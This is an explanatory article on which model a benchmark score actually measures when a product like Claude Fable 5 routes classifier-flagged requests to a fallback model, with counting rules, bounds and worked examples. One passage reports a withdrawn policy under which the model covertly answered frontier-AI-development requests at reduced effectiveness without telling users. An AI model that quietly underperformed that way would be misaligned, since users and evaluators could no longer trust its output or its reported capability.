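# Which model does a benchmark score describe when production systems route requests between models?

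## What a benchmark score can describe when several models answer under one name

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. AI developers and independent evaluators run benchmarks to compare models. Software called a harness gives the model each task and any tools it may use, such as a command line or a web browser, and records what the model returns. A grader then marks the record. The score is usually the share of tasks marked correct, often averaged over several attempts because a model can answer the same question differently each time. Results tables list this score next to a product name.

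The harness tests a whole configuration, which that one name describes poorly. The core of the configuration is the underlying model, a single set of weights, which are the numbers that training fixes and that determine how a prompt becomes a reply. The evaluator chooses a harness and an effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. On a commercial service, the developer adds safeguards and routing, and the evaluator often can see little of either. The served system is the combination of model, safeguards, routing and settings that produces the answer a customer receives.

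Changing any part of this can move the score while the name stays the same, and not always in the expected direction. *System Card* (2026), the test report that the AI company Anthropic published with its model Claude Fable 5, notes in a correction that the model did best on the Vending-Bench benchmark at high effort, not maximum effort. Digital Applied's (2026) summary of the same document lists the default conditions for the coding scores as maximum effort, default sampling and an average over five trials.

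For a long time, evaluators did not need to list routing because one set of weights answered every task in a run. This is no longer true of products that send some of their traffic to a second model, of which Fable 5 is the best documented.

### Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two products with the same weights. Fable 5 went on general sale, while Mythos 5 went only to vetted partners, at first those in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend critical software. Anthropic's developer guide, *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, lists the same price and the same input and output limits for both, but separate identifiers.

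They differ in their safety classifiers, separate AI systems that flag requests on restricted subjects. In its launch post, Anthropic named three such subjects for Fable 5: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (harvesting a model's outputs to train a competing one). When a classifier flags a request, the system uses a fallback, meaning that another model answers instead. The fallback model is Claude Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's next most capable model at the time.

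Anthropic deliberately made the safeguards' boundaries broad so that it could release Fable 5 sooner. Most requests about biology and chemistry fall back, and the company expected some harmless requests to fall back too. It put the frequency at under 5% of sessions on average, and claimed that in all other sessions Fable 5 performs effectively as well as Mythos 5. The 5% is a flag rate, the share of work on which safeguards intervened. It is a poor guide to any particular benchmark because it is measured per session rather than per question, and averaged over everything customers do, most of which has nothing to do with viruses or exploits. The classifiers could flag nearly every item in a molecular biology test while the average stayed under 5%.

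"Mythos 5" is not quite a single configuration either. Glasswing partners received it with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for selected biology researchers but keep the cybersecurity ones, and the launch post calls this arrangement Fable 5 in one passage and Mythos 5 in another. The system card uses "Mythos 5" for the model without safeguards and "Fable 5" for the model as released to the public, and Anthropic chose between them for each test. Two days after publishing the card, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on its figures for three benchmarks (FrontierCode, CursorBench and AutomationBench).

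Another safeguard, covering frontier model development such as building infrastructure to train large language models, initially worked quite differently. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Fable 5 still answered these requests itself, but Anthropic had limited its effectiveness without telling the user. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, it apologised and promised a visible fallback to Opus 4.8. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, whereas a hidden one can be narrower and quicker to ship.

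The hidden version was the worst case for measurement, because an evaluator who logged which model answered each item would have seen only Fable 5 and still have scored a weakened system.

### What happens to one flagged request

If a classifier flags a benchmark item, such as a request for a working exploit against a known flaw in a web server, what happens next depends on where the request came in.

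In Anthropic's own apps, the item goes to an Opus model within the same conversation. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user sees a notice, and the reply carries the name of the model that wrote it. The model picker then stays on Opus unless the user switches back, which may trigger another fallback because the original request is still in the conversation. If automatic switching is off, the conversation pauses until the user edits the message or sends it to another model. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so a document opened partway through an innocuous task can trigger them.

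Developers who send the flagged item through the API, the interface by which one program calls another, get a refusal by default rather than an answer from a second model. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* (June 2026 version) describes the refusal as a technically successful response with a stop reason of "refusal" and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". A script that checks only for errors will therefore miss it. A refusal can also arrive partway through an answer, in which case Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial answer.

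A developer can opt in to server-side fallback by naming up to three substitute models in the request. Opus 4.8 then tries the exploit within the same call, and the response records the change in three places: a field naming the model that produced the returned message, a marker at the point of the handover, and a list of every attempt with its token counts. (Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write.) This is a good record, though reading it takes some care:

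- If the refusal comes mid-answer and the developer is streaming the text as it appears, Opus 4.8 carries on from what Fable 5 had written, and the two models share authorship. Without streaming, Opus 4.8 answers afresh.
- After one fallback, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those turns carry no handover marker, because no model declined them.
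- If the fallback model is overloaded, the API returns the refusal after all. The same exploit item can therefore come back answered on a quiet afternoon and refused on a busy one.

The second point matters most for agentic benchmarks, where a single attempt may run to hundreds of model turns and tool calls, a sequence called a trajectory. If one turn near the start is flagged, Opus 4.8 can end up generating much of the rest.

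The system card's passage on safeguards (Anthropic, 2026) also mentions interfaces where fallback is the default, the user cannot configure it, and the software emits a separate session event at each switch. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that some evaluators tested Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, where these switches appeared in a log event and not in the answer. To find out which tasks Opus 4.8 had done, they had to search the logs.

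Software from other companies can make the switch even harder to notice. In the forum thread *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, a user who suspected a fallback learned that Cursor, a code editor, still showed the request as Fable 5. Only the usage or billing breakdown listed Opus 4.8.

### One question, three records

All this affects the score through the harness. Much depends on a setting in Inspect, a harness from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* documents three ways of handling the exploit item.

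| Setting in the harness | What the log holds | What the item contributes to the score |
|---|---|---|
| No fallback (default) | A refusal from Fable 5 | Typically zero, the same as a wrong answer |
| Fallback enabled | An answer from Opus 4.8, with the handover noted | Whatever Opus 4.8 earns |
| Fail on refusal | An error | No ordinary mark; the evaluator must decide how to treat it |

Suppose the weights behind Fable 5 can write this exploit and those of Opus 4.8 cannot. The item scores zero under the default setting and returns an error under the strict setting. With fallback enabled, it also scores zero, because Opus 4.8 attempts the task and fails. Mythos 5, given the same question with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted, would score a point. If Opus 4.8 can write the exploit too, the fallback run scores a point under Fable 5's name, while the default run still scores zero. None of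 the results recorded for Fable 5 here shows whether its weights can do the task.

By default, some of Inspect's ready-made agents retry a refused step three times and others don't retry it, which can change the number of refusals in the final log. A run with only the strict setting stops at the first refusal, so an evaluator who wants a complete set of results has to configure Inspect to continue past errors.

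### Switches that have nothing to do with safety

Rerouting is any switch to a model other than the one requested, and safety fallback is only one kind. OpenAI has also rerouted requests it judged to be cybersecurity risks. Schmalbach (2026) surveyed providers' documentation in *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* and found that many other switches come from ordinary engineering.

Limited capacity is one reason a different model may answer. OpenRouter, a service that resells access to many models, can send a request to a backup model when the first choice is down, has hit its rate limit, or refuses on content moderation grounds. An OpenRouter log that lists a different model is therefore not enough to tell whether load or safety caused the switch. Anthropic's server-side fallback switches models only when a classifier triggers it. If the requested model is overloaded or rate-limited, the developer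 gets an error instead.

Systems also route requests by cost and difficulty. Amazon's Bedrock platform offers a router that predicts how well each model in a family would answer a prompt, then picks one based on quality and price. Microsoft's Foundry has a router with settings that favour cost, quality or a balance of the two. In these cases the customer has asked for a router, so a benchmark score for the router fairly describes the product, as long as nobody reports it as the score of the best model it routes to.

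An alias can refer to different models over time. Google, for example, offers names ending in "latest" that point to the newest release. Every item in a run may well go to the same weights, but a run three months later under the same name may test different ones. Schmalbach adds cases in which the model stays the same but the service around it varies: the amount of reasoning, the use of web search, or a drop from a priority tier to a standard one.

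These causes affect benchmark scores differently. Load varies with the time of day, and if it affects items more or less at random, it adds noise. A router chooses models based on predicted difficulty. Safety fallback depends on subject matter, so it can affect almost none of the problems in a mathematics benchmark but most of the questions in a biology test. Two benchmarks run on the same afternoon through the same API can therefore describe quite different mixtures of models.

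Safety fallback has the same weakness as an alias, because both the classifiers and the substitute models change. In the apps at launch, all Fable 5 requests that the classifiers flagged for biology, chemistry or cybersecurity went to Opus 4.8. By the autumn, Anthropic was sending flagged biology and chemistry requests to the newer Opus 5, while offensive cybersecurity requests still went to Opus 4.8. It had also updated the biology classifier in August. An evaluator who repeats a June test on Fable 5 may therefore be mixing in answers from a different second model, on a different set of questions.

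The comparison models also pass some requests to other models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 on some cybersecurity requests and its successor, Opus 5.5, falls back to Opus 5 on dual-use biology, while attempts to extract either model's reasoning are blocked outright. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic again released one underlying model under two names, one for a restricted product and one for a general product (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*).

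### Four ways to count

An evaluator facing flagged items has to choose a counting rule, and each rule answers a different question.

A **blended score** includes the fallback model's answers as if they were the named model's. It estimates how often a customer with fallback switched on gets a correct result, which buyers have good reason to want to know. As a measure of Fable 5's weights, it can be too high or too low. Opus 4.8 may solve an item that Fable 5 would have missed, but on hard items it will more often miss one that Fable 5 would have solved.

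A **refusals-as-failures score** counts every flagged item as wrong. It suits a developer who calls the API with default settings and hasn't built a retry. It can make a capable model appear to lack knowledge of a whole subject, because the total doesn't distinguish refusals from mistakes.

For an **answered-only score**, the evaluator drops every item on which a switch or refusal occurred and marks the rest. All the remaining answers come from the named model, so this score is the closest an outsider using the public product can get to measuring the underlying model. But the classifiers flag items by subject, so the remaining items may be easier or harder than the full set. A comparison with a rival is therefore fair only if the evaluator rescores the rival on the same remaining items. In agentic work, this rule discards a whole attempt even if Fable 5 completed most of it before one flagged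 turn.

A **safeguards-off score** comes from running the underlying model with the relevant classifiers disabled, as Anthropic did when it tested Mythos 5. It needs no correction for fallback. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* concludes that the safeguards have made it impossible to measure Fable 5's capabilities directly, because a score without classifiers describes a system the public cannot use and a score with them can shift whenever Anthropic retunes them. This claim is too strong if it refers to the weights, since Anthropic could measure those directly, as could anyone it gave suitable access, which the independent evaluators lacked. The point about retuning is harder to answer, so any score taken with safeguards on needs a date.

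A score measured with safeguards off also needs its own label saying which classifiers were off, because a biology researcher's version of Mythos 5 still has the cybersecurity classifiers on. Even with a classifier off, the model can still decline some harmful requests because it was trained to, which is why Anthropic gives some external testers versions of its models without this harmlessness training.

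## How to calculate and bound a score that mixes two models

The four scores differ only in how they treat flagged items, so a reader who has two of them can often infer something about the others. Let f be the flag rate, a the named model's accuracy on unflagged items, b the fallback model's accuracy on flagged items, and c the accuracy the named model would have reached on the flagged items with the classifiers off.

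In an invented benchmark of 100 questions, the classifiers flag 40. Fable 5 gets 57 of the other 60 right, so a is 95%. Opus 4.8 gets 20 of the flagged 40 right, so b is 50%. Fable 5 would have got 32 of those 40 right if it had answered them, so c is 80%.

| Score | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Blended | (1 − f)a + fb | 57 + 20 = 77% |
| Refusals-as-failures | (1 − f)a | 57% |
| Answered-only | a | 57 of 60 = 95% |
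| Safeguards-off | (1 − f)a + fc | 57 + 32 = 89% |

Anyone with access to the public product can measure the first three scores. Calculating the last one requires c, which no one can measure with safeguards on because Fable 5 never finishes the flagged questions.

The formulas assume that every item counts equally and is either right or wrong. In agentic work, the fallback model often takes over a half-finished job. In that case, b is the success rate of the two models together on flagged attempts, and it may be a poor estimate of how well the fallback model would do alone.

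When an evaluator publishes the flag rate as well as two of the scores, a and b can be calculated exactly. Vals AI, a company that ranks models on public and proprietary benchmarks, published all three for SRE Bench in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). It ran Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5, with two Opus models as fallbacks. The Opus models assisted on 195 of 262 tasks, a flag rate of 74.4%. The blended score was 22.90%, or 60 tasks. It fell to 10.69%, or 28 tasks, when Vals AI counted every fallback-assisted task as a failure. Fable 5.1 therefore solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone, or 41.8%, while the assisted attempts succeeded on 32 of 195, or 16.4%. The same run can be scored as 11%, 23% or 42%, depending on whether assisted tasks are counted as failures, scored by their results or excluded. These numbers don't show why the assisted attempts did so much worse. The Opus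 models may be weaker at this work, or the flagged tasks may be harder.

### Two scores for GPQA Diamond

More often the flag rate is missing. When Vals AI tested Fable 5 in June, fallback mattered most on a few benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the model scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

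If both figures come from the same set of answers, the difference between them, 37.62%, is fb, the share of the benchmark that Opus 4.8 answered correctly in place of Fable 5. Opus 4.8 can't have answered more questions correctly than it received, so f is at least 37.6%. The remaining 55.56% is (1 − f)a. Fable 5 must have received at least that share of the questions, so f is at most 44.4%.

Substituting the lowest and highest flag rates into the formulas gives bounds on the two accuracies. At the lowest rate, Opus 4.8 would have answered every flagged question correctly and Fable 5 would have scored 89.1% on the rest. At the highest, Fable 5 would have answered every unflagged question correctly and Opus 4.8 would have scored 84.7% on the flagged ones. Fable 5's accuracy, a, is therefore between 89.1% and 100%, and Opus 4.8's accuracy, b, is between 84.7% and 100%. A higher value for one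 means a lower value for the other.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) lists the blended score as 93.18%, with an error margin of 1.94 points, and the leaderboard on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* gives the same number. The 55.56% is second-hand, from the article, but it is consistent with the number of answers. Vals AI asked each model the 198 questions under two prompting methods, for 396 answers per model. The blended score corresponds to 369 correct answers and the lower score to 220. A random percentage with two decimals would match a whole number of answers only about one time in 25. It is less certain that both scores were calculated from the same answers, although Vals AI did calculate its later pair for Fable 5.1 that way, by recounting the assisted tasks.

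In these units, the classifiers flagged between 149 and 176 of the 396 answers. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) counts 86 physics questions, 93 in chemistry and 19 in biology, which come to 172, 186 and 38 answers over the two methods. Even if the classifiers flagged every biology answer, at least 111 flags fell on other subjects. If they flagged all of the biology answers and none of the physics answers, they flagged between 60% and 74% of the chemistry answers. Fable 5 must have answered at least 48 of the 224 chemistry and biology questions itself, because the classifiers flagged at most 176 answers. This fits Anthropic's statement that most requests in these subjects fall back.

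The classifiers may have flagged some physics questions too. One of the prompting methods puts five worked examples before each question, and two are about genetics. Since the classifiers check the model's entire input, the genetics examples could have triggered a fallback on a question about quantum states. This can't have happened every time, because 198 flags would exceed the maximum of 176.

### How far the fallback model can move a score

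The safeguards-off score minus the blended score is f(c − b). Since b and c both lie between 0 and 1, replacing all of the fallback model's answers with the named model's own changes the blended score by at most f, the flag rate, in either direction. The change reaches that limit only if one model is right on every flagged item and the other is wrong on all of them.

This bound is useful when the flag rate is low. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before launch on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and recorded a blended score of 53%, with fallback on 9% of the questions. Without fallback, Fable 5 would have scored between 44% and 62%.

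A reader who also has the refusals-as-failures score can calculate a narrower range. The underlying model's score must lie between that score, which assumes the model fails every flagged item, and that score plus f, which assumes it solves them all. For SRE Bench, the range is 10.7% to 85.1%, which is so wide that it is nearly useless. For GPQA Diamond, it is 55.6% to 100%, but the low end is unrealistic because guessing among four choices would get about a quarter of the flagged questions right.

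If the underlying model is at least as good as its fallback on the flagged items, the blended score is a lower limit on the underlying model's score, and the range for Humanity's Last Exam narrows to 53% to 62%. This assumption is reasonable when the fallback is an older, less capable model from the same company, but it can fail if training makes the stronger model decline more of the flagged requests than the fallback does.

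These limits leave out ordinary sampling error. A fresh run of the same weights would also change some answers on the unflagged items.

Comparing the served system with its own fallback model avoids some of the difficulty. Opus 4.8 answers the flagged items in both cases, so the scores on those items should differ only by chance if the settings match. Any lead beyond chance must then come from the items Fable 5 answered, and dividing the overall lead by 1 − f gives Fable 5's lead on those items. On Humanity's Last Exam, the served system scored more than 7 points above Opus 4.8, which implies that Fable 5 led by at least 7.7 points on the questions it answered itself. On GPQA Diamond, Vals AI reports 92.42% for Opus 4.8 alone. The served system's lead of 0.76 points becomes 1.2 to 1.4 points on the items Fable 5 answered, which is still within the margin of error.

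GPQA Diamond also shows that a heavily mixed score can be close to the underlying model's. The trade magazine R&D World reports that Anthropic scored Mythos 5 at 94.1% and considers the benchmark saturated, meaning that the best models are too close to the ceiling for it to separate them. Opus 4.8 wrote around two-fifths of the answers behind Fable 5's 93.18%, yet that score is within a percentage point of Mythos 5's. Different test conditions could easily account for the gap. However, the scores are close because the benchmark is saturated, and they would not be this close on a benchmark where the two models differ widely.

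Fable 5's classifiers block every task in ProgramBench, a programming test, so f is 100%. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, gives ranges of 84–93% for Mythos 5 and 79–88% for Opus 4.8 on this benchmark. A blended score under Fable 5's name would be Opus 4.8's score. The refusals-as-failures score would be zero, and the answered-only score would be undefined.

### Flagged items are not a random sample

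If classifiers flagged items at random, c would equal a apart from chance variation, and the answered-only score would be a good estimate of the underlying model's score. In the invented benchmark, the 40 flagged questions were harder for both models, so the answered-only score of 95% overstates the underlying model's true score of 89%.

The fallback model's headline score can't reliably correct a blended score, because the model may do better or worse on the flagged questions than on the whole test. Opus 4.8 gets 20 of the 40 flagged questions right. Suppose it also gets 54 of the other 60, for a headline score of 74%. Subtracting 40% of 74 from the blended 77 and dividing by 0.6 gives 79%, which is 10 points below Mythos 5's headline score of 89%. Using Opus 4.8's score on the flagged questions instead would recover only a, Mythos 5's accuracy on the unflagged questions. Headline scores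 don't reliably predict the blended score either. Averaging them, weighted by each model's share of the questions, gives 83%, but the served system gets 77%.

The questions a model refuses can be harder or easier than the ones it answers. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) ran eight biomedical benchmarks and recorded refusals separately. On MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, Fable 5 refused 222 of the 1,273 questions (17.4%). It scored 79.7% with refusals counted as failures and 96.6% on the questions it answered. Step 1, the basic-science part of the exam, accounted for 92.3% of the refused questions and 45.1% of the answered ones. The refused questions were not especially hard. Of the 258 questions that Fable 5 refused or got wrong, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 each answered 215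 correctly.

Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that Fable 5 matches or beats the other models on every benchmark once refusals are excluded. Their published figures don't establish this for MedQA, because they compare Fable 5's accuracy on the 1,051 questions it answered with the other models' accuracy on all 1,273. GPT-5's 96.0% on the full set is 1,222 correct answers. Fable 5 answered only 36 questions incorrectly, so it must have refused at least 179 of the 215 easy questions it didn't get right, and GPT-5 got all of those right. GPT-5 therefore answered between 179 and 222 of the 222 refused questions correctly, which puts its accuracy on the remaining 1,051 between 95.1% and 99.2%. Fable 5's 96.6% on the same questions could be higher or lower than GPT-5's score.

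GPQA Diamond probably has the opposite bias to MedQA. If the flags fell mostly on chemistry and biology, the questions left for Fable 5 were mostly physics. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* found that the reasoning models of early 2025 gained a lot from step-by-step working in physics and lagged in chemistry and biology. Newer models may have closed the gap, but a score on mostly physics questions is still a score on a different test from the full benchmark.

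The evaluator's software, or harness, can change which items drop out. LatchBio, a company that runs biology benchmarks for AI agents, tested Fable 5.1 on SpatialBench-Verified under two harnesses. The model refused 49.3% of the time under Pi and 16.8% under Claude Code. Scores based only on answered questions would therefore cover different questions in the two runs, even though the model and benchmark were the same. On TxBench-PP, another LatchBio benchmark, Fable 5.1 answered only 7 of 100 tasks, and LatchBio said that smaller samples and differences in difficulty made a numerical comparison with Opus 5 quite hard.

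Selection can also depend on what the model does during an attempt. Outside its biosecurity tests, LatchBio found that most refusals came after Fable 5.1 had begun its analysis, typically after it had run four commands. An attempt that gives up early has fewer chances to trigger a classifier than one that works through the data, so the answered-only score may contain too many short attempts. A list of question subjects would not reveal this.

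### A flag rate needs a unit

Published flag rates for these products range from under 5% to 100%, partly because they count different things. Anthropic's average of under 5% is a share of sessions. Artificial Analysis recorded fallback on about 8% of tasks across its index. R&D World reports Anthropic's Terminal-Bench figure as 20.9% of trials.

Suppose an evaluator runs 10 tasks four times each, making 40 trials of 10,000 output tokens. In all four trials of one task, the classifiers flag the first turn, and Opus 4.8 writes the entire output. In one trial of each of two other tasks, they flag a turn near the end, and Opus 4.8 writes the last 1,000 tokens. The evaluator's company also uses the product for 160 ordinary sessions that week without a flag, and each trial counts as a session.

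| Unit | Flagged | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| Task, flagged at least once | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Trial | 6 of 40 | 15% |
| Output token, written by Opus 4.8 | 42,000 of 400,000 | 10.5% |
| Session | 6 of 200 | 3% |

If the blended score is the share of successful trials, say 28 of 40 or 70%, the right flag rate is the trial rate of 15%, and the underlying model's score lies between 55% and 85%. Using the session rate would wrongly narrow the range to 67% to 73%. The token rate is also too low, because the last 1,000 tokens of a trial may contain the entire final answer. If the benchmark instead counts a task as solved when any of its four trials succeeds, a flag on one trial can change the result for the whole task, so the evaluator needs the task rate of 30%.

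The rate has to use the unit the grader marks. Converting it from another unit requires the logs, because a 15% trial rate could mean six tasks with one flagged trial each, or one task with four and another with two.

The fallback count in a log may not equal the number of flagged attempts. UK AISI's Inspect counts the requests the fallback model served in each sample, which is Inspect's term for one attempt at an item. If Opus 4.8 took 40 turns in an attempt, the count is 40, but only one attempt was flagged. The count also includes calls made during scoring, so if a Claude model grades the answers and falls back, the sample will show a fallback even though the tested model wrote everything itself.

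### Ratings, indices and hallucination rates

The formulas work for accuracy because it is an average over items. Several numbers on leaderboards are not.

An Elo rating comes from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5, with fallback, a rating of 1932 on GDPval-AA, a test of professional work. In the standard Elo formula, a 400-point lead means ten expected wins for every loss. If a named model rated 1900 and a fallback model rated 1500 each handle half the tasks, the mixture wins about 70.5% of comparisons against an opponent rated 1500, which corresponds to a rating of 1651. Against an opponent rated 1900, it wins 29.5%, which corresponds to 1749. The mixture's rating therefore depends on which opponents it met, and it can differ from the two models' average of 1700. The flag rate limits how far the win rate can move, but when the win rate is near 100%,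 a small change in it produces a large change in rating. A drop from 99% to 94% against a given opponent lowers the rating by about 320 points.

A composite index averages several benchmarks, and its overall flag rate can badly understate the effect of fallback. For example, an index might give equal weight to a test of 900 questions with no flags and a test of 100 questions with 80 flags. Only 8% of the questions are flagged, but replacing the fallback model's answers could move the index by 40 points. The correct bound is the average of the benchmarks' flag rates, weighted as in the index. Artificial Analysis's figure of about 8% of tasks therefore can't bound the effect of fallback on its index score of 64.9, particularly as the index includes an Elo-based test.

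Penalties for wrong answers raise the limit. If a benchmark adds a point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, changing the model on one question can move the total by two points, so the limit is twice the flag rate. Artificial Analysis's knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, penalises wrong answers. Fable 5 scored 40 on it, 7 points ahead of the previous leader, but Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions. If rewards and penalties are equal, changing the model on those questions could move the score by up to 18 points.

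Hallucination rates are even harder to blend, because the denominator depends on the answers. One common definition divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model failed to get right, including those it declined. Suppose Fable 5 handles 90 questions, getting 60 right and 10 wrong and declining 20. Its rate is 10 out of 30, or 33%. Opus 4.8 takes the 10 flagged questions, gets 1 right and 8 wrong, and declines 1, for a rate of 8 out of 9, or 89%. The blended rate is 18 out of 39, or 46%, but weighting each model's rate by its share of the questions gives 39%. If the evaluator turns fallback off and counts the 10 refusals as declined questions, the rate drops to 25%, so refusals that would lower an accuracy score make the product look more truthful.

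## Developers' tests of one model with safeguards on and off

A developer can measure the effect of its safeguards by running a benchmark twice on the same weights, once with the safeguards off and once in the form customers buy. Any difference in scores beyond chance comes from the safeguards. Anthropic published five such pairs of scores on general benchmarks in its June system card, for Mythos 5 and for Fable 5 with fallback switched on.

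| Benchmark | Type of task | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Software problems that engineers have confirmed are solvable | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Larger changes across several files | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Work at a command line | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a desktop computer | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
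| Toolathlon | Office, web and data tasks using many tools | 61.7% | 61.7% | 59.9% |

Four of the pairs differ by half a point or less. That fits Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 performs about as well as Mythos 5 when no classifier triggers, but it could also mean that Opus 4.8 is a good substitute. On OSWorld-Verified, Mythos 5 leads Opus 4.8 by only 1.6 points. If Opus 4.8 had taken over a quarter of the attempts, and those attempts were typical, Fable 5's score would have dropped by 0.4 points. The tie on OSWorld-Verified is therefore weak evidence that the classifiers rarely triggered, as is the one on Toolathlon, where Mythos 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 1.8 points.

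SWE-bench Pro is more informative because Mythos 5 leads the fallback model by 11.1 points. Handing over a quarter of typical attempts would have lowered Fable 5's score by about 2.8 points. The score fell by 0.3 points, which corresponds to handing over under 3% of attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, the half-point drop corresponds to about 7% of attempts, but it could easily be chance. Anthropic ran the 500 problems five times each, and the difference between two runs of that size has a standard error (the typical variation when a test is repeated) of up to 0.6 points.

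Mythos 5 and Fable 5 both scored 61.7% on Toolathlon, which is 200 successes in 324 trials (108 tasks, run three times each). However, Mythos 5 solved 63 tasks (58.3%) on all three tries, while Fable 5 solved 60 (55.6%). Anthropic presents Mythos 5's result on all three tries as a new record for reliability, but Fable 5 only matched the older Mythos Preview. The three-task difference may be chance, or fallbacks may have caused Fable 5 to fail one trial of tasks that the model otherwise solves every time.

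Anthropic also chose which benchmarks to report for both products. All five involve coding or using a computer, and none tests mathematics, science or long documents. For BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Anthropic writes that it ran both products but gives only Mythos 5's score. For LAB-Bench FigQA, which uses figures from biology papers, it reports that the classifiers lowered Fable 5's score but doesn't give the number. The five pairs of scores therefore can't establish how much the safeguards typically lower scores across all subjects.

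### The Terminal-Bench calculation

Terminal-Bench 2.1 is the only one of the five benchmarks with a clear gap, and the only one for which Anthropic published a flag rate. Anthropic ran each of its 89 tasks five times, for 445 trials, using the mini-SWE-agent harness and "high" effort setting for all three Claude models. It had just switched to this harness because commands in the previous one timed out 2.7 times as often at a higher effort setting, which made the scores noisier.

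Mythos 5 succeeded in 88% of trials, Fable 5 in 84.3%, and Opus 4.8 in 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a classifier flagged something and Opus 4.8 completed the rest of the trajectory. Fable 5's percentages match 375 successes and 93 flagged trials out of 445.

If Opus 4.8 did as well on the flagged trials as it does on the whole benchmark, and Fable 5 did as well on the others as Mythos 5 does on the whole benchmark, the blended score should be the average of the two models' scores, weighted by their shares of the trials:

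0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9%

That is about 387 successes, 12 more than Fable 5 achieved. Although a classifier triggered and Opus 4.8 took over in only about a fifth of the trials, Fable 5 lost 3.7 points (70%) of its 5.3-point lead over Opus 4.8.

The flagged trials must account for the loss, apart from chance. In the unflagged ones, the same weights worked under the same conditions as in the Mythos 5 run, so their success rate should be the same as Mythos 5's on comparable trials. Spreading the whole 3.7 points over 20.9% of the trials gives a loss of 17.7 points on each:

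3.7 ÷ 0.209 = 17.7

The 17.7-point difference is between c, the success rate Mythos 5 would have had on the flagged trials, and b, the rate after Opus 4.8 took over. The calculation doesn't give either rate separately. If the flagged trials were of average difficulty for Mythos 5, c would be 88% and b about 70%. If they were harder, both rates would be lower by the same amount.

That number is approximate because of rounding. No whole number of successes out of 445 comes to 88.0%, so the figure in the summary table is probably the 88% from the text with a decimal place added. If so, Mythos 5 had between 390 and 393 successes, and the loss on flagged trials was between 16 and 19 points, still about three times the 5.3-point gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 on the whole benchmark.

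### Why the flagged trials lost so much

Opus 4.8 may be much further behind Mythos 5 on the kind of task that triggers the classifiers. The gap between the two models would have to be wider on those tasks, because Mythos 5 faced the same 89 tasks and general difficulty would affect its score too. If this explains the whole loss, Opus 4.8 trails by 17.7 points on the flagged trials and by only about 2 points on the rest, for an overall deficit of 5.3 points.

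This is plausible because the classifiers detect cybersecurity work, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 is much better than Opus 4.8 at skills such as developing exploits. But Terminal-Bench is a general test, and Anthropic doesn't list the tasks that triggered a fallback. Some may have been routine system administration that resembled an attack, and there is no obvious reason for Mythos 5 to have an unusually large lead on those.

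Switching models partway through a task may itself lower performance. Opus 4.8 has to continue from the files Fable 5 has edited and the commands it has run, and infer the plan behind them. It might have done better with its own approach. The task's time limit could make this worse if Opus 4.8 has to spend some of the remaining time retracing earlier steps.

In *ContinuityBench*, Pandey and Singh (2026) tested whether a model can recall earlier facts when it takes over a conversation from another provider's model. They planted facts such as invented names and dates early in the conversation, then simulated an outage at a chosen turn to trigger the switch. They asked the new model about one of the facts and had a language model judge the answer. Over 750 switches, the new model recalled the fact 99.2% of the time if it received the whole conversation, and almost never if it received only the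 latest message.

The near-zero result is unsurprising because the latest message didn't contain the fact. It may also exaggerate the problem with existing routers. Pandey and Singh, who work for a company with its own routing system, treat sending only the latest message as standard practice. But they also write that LiteLLM, a widely used router, forwards the identical request after a failure, and that requests in the usual chat format contain the full history. Such a router would keep the context.

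The 99.2% result is more relevant to Terminal-Bench because Anthropic's server-side fallback sends the substitute model the same request that the original model received. Losing the conversation is therefore unlikely to be why Opus 4.8 failed. But ContinuityBench doesn't measure success on tasks like completing a half-written program, which is much harder than recalling a name.

Any loss in performance from switching models would probably depend on how long the second model is used. On Terminal-Bench, Opus 4.8 generated the rest of the trajectory after a switch. When Anthropic later ran teams of agents on ProgramBench, the fallback model wrote at least one turn in 72% of attempts but under 1% of all turns.

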